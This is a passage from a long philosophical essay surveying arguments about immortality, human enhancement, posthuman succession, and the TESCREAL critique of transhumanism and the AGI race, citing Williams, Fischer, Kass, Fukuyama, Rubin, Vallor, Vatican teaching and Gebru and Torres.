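1. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it would be me, and if that life would suit the aims I have now.
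2. I have a reason to go on living only while I have categorical desires.
3. Over an endless life, my character would either stay much the same or change.
4. If it stayed the same, everything that could matter to someone of that character would eventually have happened to me, and my categorical desires would run out.
5. If it changed, the later life would suit different aims from mine, and it is doubtful that I have any reason now to want it.
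6. Therefore an endless life is not worth wanting.

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer takes the fifth step to mean that the survivor could be you in the strict sense, but you might be unable to see why that life would be worth living. Others sometimes take it to mean that the survivor would no longer be you.

Fischer thinks the fourth step is wrong for several reasons. Williams asks for an activity that would be absorbing forever, as if an immortal had to choose only one. Eating lobster at every meal would soon become dull, but an endless life could mix friendship, work, art and exercise, just as a good ordinary life does. Williams also seems to require that an endless life never be boring. We don't expect this of mortal lives, which can include long stretches of tedium and even pain and still be well worth living.

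In his main reply, Fischer distinguishes two sorts of pleasure. Some are "self-exhausting". A person who climbs Mount Whitney to conquer a fear of heights may be delighted to have done it and never want to do it again. Others are "repeatable", because we can enjoy them fully and still want them again later. His example is listening to Bach's second partita for solo violin, which he can't imagine growing tired of if he doesn't play it constantly. A life of only self-exhausting pleasures would eventually run out of them, but he sees no reason why the repeatable ones should run out.

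Fischer argues that we expect our characters to change over an ordinary life and don't dread it. Someone who loves the excitement of Manhattan may foresee wanting warmth and quiet in old age without thinking it would be better to die first. He thinks what matters is how the change comes about, so we can look forward to a new character that results from reflecting on experience, even if not to one produced by brainwashing.

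Repeatable pleasures may give someone a reason to stay alive, but a life with only those pleasures wouldn't be very full. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, therefore add projects directed at other people and the world. New diseases keep appearing, so medical researchers are unlikely to run out of work, and other people will keep writing novels. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and his supporters picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, which a reader with enough time must finish. But the library keeps growing, and we can get something new from a book when we return to it after other experiences. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works and may never finish finding out.

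Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, offer a different reply that does not depend on repeatable pleasures. They distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting condition. Someone tired of a song they have heard too often has the first kind and can turn the song off, while EM has the second and is bored with everything. Williams has to show that an endless life would produce habitual boredom, and they conclude that he gives no persuasive reason to think it must.

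These replies defeat the claim that boredom would be inevitable, but boredom might still be likely. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, grants that an immortal would always have more paintings to see, but he thinks that after millions of them, one more wouldn't be new in a way that mattered. Nobody has lived long enough to test this. Jonas's point about memory may even be a reason to expect less boredom, because someone who had forgotten a book could enjoy it again as if for the first time.

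Some philosophers doubt that the dispute has a general answer. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Nagasawa's *Pro-Immortalism and Pro-Mortalism* also argues that nobody can establish a general verdict for or against immortality. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, in which a few people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

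### Freedom from ageing is not immortality

Whether that bet is reasonable depends on whether you can get out of it. People could still die if medicine stopped ageing. Even in Bostrom's model, about half of the people whom superintelligence freed from ageing would be dead within 1,000 years. First Things' *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)* compares a body that doesn't age to an old car, which will stop working eventually but not at any particular time. Uploads with backup copies might last much longer, but someone could still delete every copy.

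EM could die too, because she needed to keep taking the elixir, and she stopped when she no longer wanted to live. Her story is a good reason to keep a way to die, but a poor one to refuse the elixir at 42, unless the whole of the next 300 years was bad. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* concludes that life can be desirable for an "immortal" whom something could still kill. Gorman's warning is strongest for someone who would be stuck with the result, since a person who can stop at any time loses much less if the bet goes badly.

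Williams's argument therefore applies fully only to people who can't die or can't bring themselves to. Kass's argument about virtue has the same limit. A woman who doesn't age can still run into a burning house to save a child, and if she had centuries ahead of her, she would be risking more than we would. That might also make her less willing to do it, and a society of very long-lived people could become timid.

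Kass's argument about seriousness does apply to people who merely stop ageing, because it depends on having a deadline in view. A person with perhaps 1,000 years left has little reason to hurry. *Indefinite Longevity* notes that the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet looked forward to this. He thought that if people lived too long to count their days, they would stop fearing death and live more freely. Temperament may determine whether Kass or Condorcet is right about a given person.

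Jonas's argument about newcomers doesn't require immortality either. It would begin to apply if people lived to 200, and would grow stronger with every further century. Of all these arguments, it holds up best when life is very long rather than endless. But it concerns what would happen if nearly everyone lived that long, and gives no individual a selfish reason to refuse a very long life.

### When death becomes a choice

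So far, nobody has had to choose whether to grow old. If treatments for ageing worked, people who believe mortality is good for them would have to refuse or stop treatment.

This is a particular problem for Jonas, who suggests that we may need a "nonnegotiable limit" (quoted in *Indefinite Longevity*) to make us use our time well. A limit that you set for yourself is negotiable, since someone who plans at 50 to stop treatment at 90 knows that they can later change the plan. *Indefinite Longevity* doubts that an act of will could replace natural necessity, and concludes that choosing mortality may be more than we can ask of human beings.

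Kass argues that frailty weakens our attachment to life and so makes death easier to accept. Healthy people would cling to life more because they would be losing a good life rather than a painful one. The President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, made a similar point in a 2005 report that *In Whose Image Shall We Die?* quotes. After praising the calm death of Socrates, the council asked whether people who were still sound in body and mind could ever accept death so peacefully, and whether their friends would let them go.

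Kass gives one example of somebody who chose mortality. In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her, but he chooses to go home to his wife, Penelope, who will grow old. But Odysseus was choosing a particular person and place. His decision would be better evidence of how he viewed mortality itself if Calypso had offered to make Penelope immortal too.

Choosing to extend one's life doesn't show that mortality is bad for us. People often choose things that harm them, and Kass says that the limit on our lives is a blessing whether we know it or not. Someone could take a life-extending treatment every year and sincerely believe that the world was better before it existed. But anyone who wants to keep the limit for everyone would have to support banning the treatment, which would make other people die for a benefit they deny receiving.

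The defender would also have to say where the limit should be. Kass asks people who want only a few more years why, if ten would be reasonable, they shouldn't have fifteen or twenty, and he finds no principle that would tell them where to stop. The question is just as hard for him to answer, because medicine has already helped many people live much longer than they otherwise would have. He suggests that evolution may have set our lifespan to suit raising new generations. Even if it did, the lifespan that suits passing on genes and customs need not be the best one for the person living it.

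### What a limit does to the risk calculation

If extra years eventually stop adding value, it makes less sense to gamble for them. Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk *p* of up to about 97% that superintelligence kills everyone. As an illustration, suppose that the value of a life stops growing at the equivalent of 120 further years, so that 120 replaces 1,400 in his formula. The condition for launching becomes

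(1 − *p*) × 120 > 40, or *p* < 1 − 40/120 ≈ 67%.

The 120-year cap is arbitrary, since Kass, Jonas and Williams don't put a number on the value of a long life. A cap of 80 years would lower the threshold to 50%, and one of 50 years would lower it to 20%. The threshold reaches zero only when a successful launch is worth no more than the 40 years the average person already expects.

The cap lowers the acceptable risk much more for the young than for the old, a difference the average doesn't show. Without a cap, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 99%, and someone with 60 years left a risk of up to 96%. With the cap at 120, the older person's threshold falls only to 92%, while the younger person's falls to 50%. The belief that a life can be long enough is therefore a reason for caution mainly for people with most of their lives ahead of them.

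Kass thinks that people freed from death would be worse off than we are, which is a stronger claim than that extra years eventually stop adding value. If he is right, and if people could not resist extending their lives, then launching a superintelligence whose only benefit was longer life would not be worthwhile even at no risk. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim gets a much weaker conclusion. A 67% chance of killing everyone is still an appalling risk, but most people who reject it probably have reasons unrelated to the value of living to 150.

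The dragon fable is a poor guide to such a gamble because a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. In the fable, the king could save 700,000 people by firing the missile a week early, but a miss would set the project back by four years, so Bostrom has him wait and order more checks.

### From one death to the end of the species

If Kass, Jonas and Williams are all correct, it would not be good for a person to live for ever, and it might not be good to live for 1,000 years either. It would not follow that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be bad, because a species doesn't get bored and has no categorical desires to exhaust.

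Kass and Jonas can accept a person's death partly because children will carry on, and extinction would take that consolation away. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who shares Williams's doubts about immortality, also thinks it matters greatly to us that humanity continues. But someone could want new generations without wanting them to be human. Digital children would also see the world for the first time. They might even have limited lifespans, in which case the argument for mortality would give no reason to object to them, even though *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct.

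Transhumanists can also use the idea that the old should make way for the young. Kass writes that if our children are to flourish, "we must wither and give ground." Moravec pictured humanity doing the same for its machines. Kass could reply that children inherit a human life and a human tradition, while machines would replace both. This is reasonable, but it depends on the value of being human rather than the value of dying.

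Kass comes closest to linking the argument about mortality to extinction when he claims that the new immortals would not be like us at all. If so, humanity could end without anyone dying, once everyone had become immortal. Biologists would still classify these people as *Homo sapiens*, so to call the change an extinction, Kass would need to show that mortality is essential to human nature.

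## The case from human nature and religion

Some critics believe that being human has worth in itself, and that posthuman projects deny this. They want to protect more than mortality. Many argue from religious faith, but several want to persuade atheists too.

### Equal rights and a shared nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share. People differ greatly in strength, beauty and intelligence, so anyone who gives them the same basic rights must believe that they share something more important than these differences. Fukuyama calls it "Factor X". He thinks it is the way reason, language, emotion and moral choice come together in a whole human being, rather than any one of them alone, and he traces it to the genes that members of our species share.

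Genetic engineering could break this link. If some parents could give their children very different abilities and temperaments, their descendants might differ from everyone else in kind. They might then claim greater rights, and the rest of us would have lost our grounds for refusing. In 2004, when Foreign Policy magazine asked several thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama chose transhumanism and suggested that equality might be its first victim. He wants governments to regulate biotechnology rather than ban it, allowing treatments for disease and restricting enhancement.

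Bostrom answered him and Kass in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, the claim to basic respect that every person has equally. The other is the quality of being worthy or honourable, which some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why posthumans should lack either. Western societies once reserved full moral status for a minority of men and later extended it to men without property, women and people who weren't white. Bostrom thinks they could extend it again, to posthumans, without taking it from anyone.

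Greater ability doesn't obviously bring greater rights, either. Thomas Jefferson observed in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that the moral status of persons depends on meeting a threshold, and that exceeding it doesn't give anyone a higher status.

This is a good answer to the claim that equality logically requires a shared biology, but the history Bostrom cites is less comforting than he suggests. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes argued that the excluded people shared the nature of those who excluded them, which is the argument Fukuyama fears losing. In those cases, the powerful also extended rights to the weak. Ordinary humans would need posthumans to do the same for them, and posthumans might set the threshold for rights too high for humans to meet, as we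 have done with chimpanzees.

A common objection to Fukuyama is that human nature has always changed. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, spread through many populations within the last 10,000 years. Bostrom adds that our tools and institutions are part of what we are, and that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman. Being able to read, fly and survive infections that killed most of our ancestors' children has not degraded us.

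The objection that human nature has always changed refutes the view that it is fixed. It weakens Fukuyama's argument less, because that argument requires only that people be alike at any one time. The evolution of adults' ability to digest milk, for example, never threatened to split humanity into castes. A long history of change also doesn't show that every further change would be safe, just as the constant change in languages doesn't prevent some from dying out.

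Fukuyama's argument from equality has no force if everyone changes together, as in universal uploading, because nobody is left behind to be inferior. His second argument, that our good and bad traits depend on each other, would still apply. He thinks people who were never aggressive couldn't defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. This is plausible for jealousy, but it's hard to believe that any good trait depends on dementia. Bostrom points out that our evolved nature is a source of murder and racism as well as love. Even where two traits are linked, their present balance may not be the best one, as the reversal test was meant to show. Fukuyama's second argument therefore supports changing ourselves slowly more than it supports never changing ourselves.

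### Rubin on diversity and nihilism

The political theorist Charles Rubin complains that transhumanists can't say what they are aiming for. His *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) examines the documents the movement used to introduce itself to the public, mainly Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* and Max More's *Principles of Extropy*. Both promise health, happiness and long life, which almost everyone wants. Rubin argues that these words lose their usual meaning when applied to beings who are no longer human.

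Rubin's example is David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom. Pearce wants to re-engineer brains so that people are always blissfully happy, and then to rescue every other creature that can suffer, on this planet or any other. Rubin asks us to imagine that someone else's rescue fleet reaches us first and offers to rebuild our psychology and ecosystems for our own good. We would be terrified, and he suggests that "any sufficiently advanced act of benevolence is indistinguishable from malevolence."

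Rubin argues that because transhumanists can't describe the posthuman good, they offer choice and diversity instead. More, for example, wants each individual to decide how to change or whether to stay the same. Rubin doubts that this would leave much room for people who like being human, because transhumanists also hold that enhancement is so attractive that only irrational people would turn it down. He compares it to television in the United States of his day, where buyers could choose from many kinds of set and channel package but hardly anyone refused on principle to own one. Enhancement could likewise produce a great variety of posthumans and leave almost no humans.

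The choice might not stay free, either. The *FAQ* leaves most decisions about enhancing children to their parents' consciences, but would let the state stop a parent from making a genetic change that drastically reduced a child's options. Rubin notes that refusing a child a necessary blood transfusion can already count as neglect. Once most children are enhanced, leaving a child unenhanced might look like neglect too.

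Rubin concedes that none of this proves that humans would die out. He claims only that someone who values diversity would have no grounds for complaint if they did, and he seems to be right. Universal uploading might produce a thousand new kinds of mind and a varied culture. To object, a lover of variety would have to want humans in particular to be part of it, like the commenter who hoped to keep some of the old forests. That objection depends on valuing humans for more than the diversity they add.

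The *FAQ* answers that we should value being humane rather than being human. On this view, compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be better are worth keeping, and the rest of human nature is only a starting point. Rubin replies that these qualities are good because of the kind of creature we are. Compassion matters to beings who live in separate bodies and can suffer, and a hive mind would have no use for it. We admire people who try to improve because improving is hard, and it wouldn't be if they could buy an upgrade.

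Rubin's reply succeeds against Pearce, whose euphoric beings might have nothing to be compassionate about. It is weaker against a cautious transhumanist, who could keep separate minds and some difficulty in life because they make compassion and effort possible. Rubin has shown that humane qualities need certain conditions, but he hasn't shown that only *Homo sapiens* can meet them.

His most serious charge is nihilism. He argues that transhumanists reject nature, tradition and religion as guides to how we should live, but also admit that posthuman values may be beyond our understanding. They therefore can't justify the changes they seek by appealing to either. He thinks this leaves them with only the will to overcome whatever limit comes next. In his view, they would cure disease to reach any alternative to the present condition, imaginable or not, rather than for the sake of human health.

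Rubin quotes Bostrom's reassurance that many enhancements would be modest, that we may already hold some posthuman values without fully understanding them, and that we could explore the rest step by step. Bostrom also remarked that Christians face a similar puzzle, because a soul purified for heaven might be too different from the original sinner to be the same person. Rubin takes this as an admission that transhumanism is a faith. He considers it a stranger faith than biblical religion, which leads towards its unknowable end through acts of self-discipline that people can understand, and asks them to submit to a power greater than their own. Transhumanists, he argues, would reach their own unknowable end by increasing their power without limit.

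"Nihilism" is too strong a word for people who want to end dementia. A change can also be worthwhile even if we don't know where it will lead. A ten-year-old can't understand much of what adults care about, but growing up is still worthwhile. Adults can tell the child this, whereas nobody can tell us whether becoming posthuman is worthwhile, at least at first. When the first posthumans report that they are glad they changed, we may wonder whether the change itself altered what makes them glad.

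### Kirsch and the humanist's dilemma

The poet and critic Adam Kirsch thinks people who want a future without humans deserve to be taken seriously. His book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who believe that humans are essentially destroyers and that the Earth would be better off if we, or at least our civilisation, disappeared. Kirsch calls the revolt "a spiritual development of the first order", because both groups offer a demanding moral cause to people who trust science and have no religion.

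An environmentalist who hopes for an empty Earth wants human extinction in the broad sense, with no heirs. Transhumanists who accept the end of *Homo sapiens* nearly always expect heirs, and would regard the environmentalist's empty planet as the worst catastrophe possible.

Kirsch doesn't welcome either future, and says that neither literature nor liberalism could flourish in a posthuman one. But he can't find good grounds for opposing it, because transhumanists appeal to the same freedom, reason and moral autonomy that humanists believe in. He writes that setting a limit on progress in the name of the natural order would be "the classic posture of the reactionary". He ends by hoping that we are not unlucky enough to belong to the last generation.

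Rubin, reviewing the book in "Humanity Does Not Strike Back" (*The New Atlantis*), considers this a surrender. He denies that transhumanists have a special claim to freedom and autonomy, because the scientific materialism they rely on puts both in doubt. This argument is weak, since many humanists are also materialists and face the same difficulty. His stronger argument questions Kirsch's admiration for the rebels' self-sacrifice. Kirsch sees the replacement of humans by machines as a kind of renunciation, like giving up having children, but Rubin points out that Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular advocate of uploading, promises immortality and new sexual pleasures.

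Rubin also borrows from Jonas, who thought we have a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Kirsch admits that if we knew our species would vanish in 50 years, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. Rubin asks how much more absurd they would be if we had chosen that end as a goal. People maintain institutions and raise children for the sake of their descendants, and he sees little point in maintaining anything if there will be none. He thinks this also explains why the extinction of a species differs from the death of a person, which can be part of a meaningful life because we are links in a chain of generations.

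This argument is powerful against the environmentalists, but whether it applies to the transhumanists depends on who counts as a descendant. If everyone is uploaded, someone will still read the books and repair the bridges, so the parents' work won't have been wasted. Rubin says that superintelligences would be incomprehensible to us, so working for them would be as pointless as working for nobody. That may be true of a mind that shared none of our interests, but it is a poor description of an uploaded daughter who remembers her mother.

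Kirsch's concession is premature for another reason. It is not reactionary for a humanist who values freedom to oppose a project without wanting to forbid it, or to ask for a very good argument before anyone takes an irreversible step.

### When "superhuman" means faster

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, looks for the denial of human worth in everyday talk about AI. She observes that headlines and researchers keep describing AI as "superhuman" or about to become so. But she argues that present AI tools are "dark inside," with no consciousness, no ability to feel pain or joy, and no sense of their place in the world.

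At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that humans could lose control of it, how a system with no empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. On this view, calling such a system superhuman assumes that being human consists of solving problems, and the machine surpasses us only under that narrowed definition. OpenAI's charter uses a similarly narrow standard when it defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

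Bengio's argument doesn't depend on "superhuman" meaning "more than a person". A chess program is superhuman at chess, and nobody thinks it is more than a person. An AI that was superhuman at hacking or planning could be dangerous even if it experienced nothing, so Vallor's point is no reason to worry less about controlling AI. She agrees that powerful AI urgently needs better governance. The large gains in AI capability since she wrote don't refute her either, because she wasn't arguing that AI systems would stay bad at tasks.

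Her argument matters more for the question of succession. If people's worth lies in what they can accomplish, then replacing them with something that accomplishes more is an improvement, and it is hard to say why anyone should mind. Some successionists have already recognized this problem, including Faggella, whose "worthy successor" must have moral value as well as ability. Vallor's criticism applies to those who think intelligence alone gives a successor the right to inherit.

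*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis, similarly warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same encourages us to value people for the work they can do. It insists that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person have the same dignity as anyone else. The unconscious patient would be a difficult case for Vallor, who appeals to conscious experience. The Vatican avoids this difficulty by arguing that God created every human being in his image, but readers must accept that religious claim.

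### The body in Catholic teaching

In a footnote to the same document, the Vatican distinguishes transhumanists, who expect technology to overcome our biological limits, from "posthumanists", who think it will change us so much that we may no longer be truly human. It accuses both of seeing the body as an obstacle rather than as part of who a person is.

The accusation rests on an old Catholic doctrine that spirit and matter together form a single human nature, so the soul is not a separate thing housed in the body. On this view, the usual description of uploading as moving a mind from one container to another is confused. Even a scan that recorded everything the brain did would not contain the person. If everyone uploaded, a Catholic could conclude that humanity had died out in the broad sense too, even if the programs seemed happy.

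The accusation that transhumanists despise the body fits some of them better than others. Moravec did want minds to leave their bodies. But Bostrom imagines a posthuman who begins by feeling stronger and enjoying music more, and someone who hopes to keep a healthy body for 1,000 years can hardly despise it.

The Church doesn't object to overcoming limits as such. The Vatican is glad that technology has "remedied countless evils which used to harm and limit human beings", and describes human invention as a way of working with God to perfect the world. It also says that we can learn a great deal from an illness, as we can from a reconciliation or a sunset. These views are consistent, because a person can learn from being ill and still be right to take medicine.

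The Christian case differs most clearly from philosophical defences of mortality in its attitude to death. Christians hope for endless life and expect God to raise the dead in their bodies, so they can't agree with Williams that any endless life would become unbearable. They object to seeking it through technology rather than from God. The Vatican holds that only communion with God can satisfy our longing for fulfilment, and that people who turn to AI for it are making an idol of something humans built, and so would be worshipping themselves.

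Francis's successor, Leo XIV, wrote about AI at greater length in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published in May 2026. He quoted it on 30 October in an address to AI scientists, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). In the quoted passage, he teaches that so-called artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body, and that they don't know from within what love, work or friendship means. He told the scientists that machines are tools rather than persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could hide the responsibility of the humans behind them and leave people harmed by the machines facing "a faceless entity", in the English text.

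Two of the address's five points bear on succession, though none mentions uploading, transhumanism or death. Leo XIV began by denying that the future of AI is predetermined, and said people have a responsibility to reject some of its uses. This contradicts Sutton's view that succession is inevitable. Later he said that intelligent technologies must never become ends in themselves. A successionist could agree, but reply that an AI with a rich inner life would no longer be a mere technology.

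Much therefore depends on whether a machine could ever have an inner life. The passage from the encyclical describes AI in the present tense, but the Vatican had gone further in 2025, claiming that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions. One doesn't need to be Catholic to make this philosophical claim. The philosopher John Searle argued for decades, without appealing to God, that running a program is not enough for understanding.

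Much of the address does not depend on faith either. Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, endorses all five points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). In his remarks at a meeting earlier that day, he argued from cognitive science and his experience of building a company.

### Kingsnorth's Machine and the "death cult"

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who spent years as an environmental activist before he joined the Orthodox Church, is less willing to accept technology. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the alliance of technology, money and state power that has uprooted people and is replacing the natural world with one under human control. He thinks traditional cultures were built on the past, people, place and prayer, and that the Machine offers science, the self, sex and screens instead. He sees transhumanism as the last stage of this much older process,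 in which humans, having remade everything around them, remake themselves.

Kingsnorth wants people to resist by setting limits for themselves, much as monks do. Each person or community would decide which technologies to refuse and keep to that decision. He publishes his essays online and doesn't claim to have escaped the technology he criticizes.

Kingsnorth does not fit easily into Kirsch's account, because he shares the radical environmentalists' grief for the natural world but draws the opposite conclusion about humanity. He thinks the same force threatens both nature and humanity. His argument is harder to test than Fukuyama's or Rubin's because the Machine includes so much, including antibiotics and contraception as well as future brain scanning. A reader can share his sense of loss without sharing his belief, which depends on his faith, that one spiritual rebellion explains all of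 it.

At a festival debate that Edwards reports in *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, the physicist and neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín called transhumanism "a death cult". He described it as a pseudo-religion that uses scientific language and whose goal is to extinguish the human condition while we applaud. He also thinks transhumanists hold two incompatible beliefs, that we are machines and that we have something like souls to upload.

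The label is odd if taken literally. Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who has run for political office, had just told the same audience that death is a technical problem. He asked who had lost someone they loved, and called transhumanism a humanitarian project to prevent more such losses. Transhumanists can also return the insult, as Bostrom did in his fable of the dragon.

Gómez-Marín must mean that a movement can try to save every individual and still end the human way of living. That is possible, and universal uploading would be an example. But "cult" suggests people who want this ending for its own sake, and few transhumanists do. Most think the benefits would justify it, or deny that anything of value would end. The charge of inconsistency is also hasty. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern of activity that a brain or a computer could carry is treating it as something like software,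 and doesn't have to believe in a soul. Whether the pattern would be the same person is a separate question.

### Believers who welcome enhancement

Not all religious people oppose transhumanism. The nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its dead. A group of Latter-day Saints founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Mormons have a particular reason to be interested, because their church teaches that humans can become like God. There is also a Christian Transhumanist Association.

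These believers point out that Jesus healed the sick, and that Christians have rarely thought it impious to keep doing so with better tools. They can also quote the Vatican's statement that humans work with God to perfect creation. The word "transhumanism" itself has a Christian precursor. Dante invented the verb "trasumanar" in his *Paradiso* to describe passing beyond the human on the way to God, and the Vatican quotes that poem when it describes the joy of understanding.

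A critic such as Rubin would answer that Dante didn't get there by his own power. For most Christians, God gives the new life and people receive it, so building it in a laboratory misses the point even if the result looks similar. Religious transhumanists reply that God often works through human effort, as in medicine. The dispute is theological, and an atheist can't settle it. But it does show that belief in God doesn't rule out a posthuman future without a further view about what God wants humans to do for themselves.

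### What only faith can supply

Most of the premises in this debate don't require religion. An atheist can believe that equality depends on a shared nature, that "diversity" is too thin a goal, or that people are worth more than their output. An atheist can even accept that the body is essential to the person, since some secular philosophers hold that each of us simply is a human animal. The premises that do require faith are that God made humans in his image, that only God can fulfil us, and that seeking fulfilment from our own machines is idolatry.

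The difference matters most when the successors would be better off than we are. Someone who believes that God wants humans to exist has a reason to preserve the species that the successors' greater happiness could not outweigh. Secular critics usually have to compare a future with humans to one with their successors. They can say that the successors might not be conscious, that equality might collapse during the transition, or, as Nicholas Agar does, that some goods are valuable only to beings like us. If those worries were answered, they would have to decide whether they loved humanity for its qualities, which others might have more of, or simply because it is ours.

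## The political case against replacing humanity

Torres's objection to a posthuman future concerns a fairly small group of people with money and a shared set of ideas, and what would happen to everyone else if that group succeeded. It doesn't depend on God, the value of death or a theory of human nature. Torres used to hold many of these ideas. They told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they began as a critic of transhumanism, then decided the technologies were inevitable and it would be better to join the movement and help it go well. They later turned against it and developed the political case with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias.

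### Seven movements under one name

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL, gave companies the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a human-level AI that might improve itself into a superintelligence. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that the acronym began as a way to save space. The paper became unmanageable when they listed each person's ties to the movements, since Bostrom alone had ties to almost all of them.

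The dates below are mostly those in Globaia's guide to the paper.

| Movement | Began | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to overcome human limits |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, lifespan and wealth can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word) | Self-improving AI will soon make change too fast to understand |
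| Cosmism (modern form) | 2010 | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | 2017 (the word) | We should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well |

Torres treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of transhumanism in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023). Rationalism grew up around LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, founded in 2009. Longtermism developed among effective altruists who had worked out how many people the future might contain. Torres thinks all seven belong together because the same people founded and funded several of them, and because they share a hope for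 an immortal, posthuman civilisation among the stars. Many of their members also fear that AGI will kill everyone before this can happen.

### Eugenics and the start of the AI race

The paper's most serious accusation is that these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this a second wave of eugenics. Julian Huxley links the two waves, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

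Transhumanists usually reply that eugenicists used the power of the state, whereas transhumanists want individuals and parents to choose. Torres, like Rubin, suspects that the choice would not stay free for long. But Torres told Sirius that altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances.

The movements' historical links to eugenics prove little on their own. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped to found modern statistics, and that does not discredit statistics. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence about the movements' members today, and they offer several examples. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for the racial slur in the email, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for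 scoring people in the movement that deducted points for an IQ below 120. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence Torres and many others consider racist.

Their example of "dysgenic pressures" is also weaker than it looks. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk includes this category, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. But he adds that IQ scores have been rising, and that evolution is so slow that other developments will probably make the issue irrelevant. It is fair to object to the category, but misleading to suggest that he was very worried about it.

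This evidence shows that some influential members have held ugly views about race and intelligence, but it doesn't show how common those views are. It is also relevant to human extinction, because anyone who ranks people's worth by their intelligence would have to rank a much more intelligent machine above every human. But transhumanists can reject that ranking and still want to live for 1,000 years.

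Gebru and Torres have better evidence that these ideas helped start the race to build AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and spoken at its conferences. His co-founder Demis Hassabis also attended transhumanist meetings. Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk, Altman and Thiel were among the founders of OpenAI, which started five years after DeepMind. Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

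Gebru recalls that in those early years, many AI researchers laughed at Musk's talk of dangerous superintelligence. This supports the thesis, because few people would have tried to build AGI for money when most of the field considered the goal absurd. The founders needed some other reason to take it seriously, and many had found one in these movements.

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and applies the thesis only to the race for AGI, not to AI in general. The *First Monday* paper likewise acknowledges that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. *TESCREAL*, a more recent encyclopedia entry by Torres, presents the thesis as an account of the race's "root causes". Even if that is correct, profit may now be enough to keep the race going. A company with no interest in posthumans would still have to keep up with its competitors, so persuading every transhumanist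 to give up on creating posthumans might not slow the race much.

Some of the paper's criticism doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for harm they cause now. Gebru and Torres also argue that a system meant to do everything can't be made safe, because nobody can design tests for every possible use. They would prefer tools with a definite purpose that engineers can check.

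### Who counts as a TESCREAList

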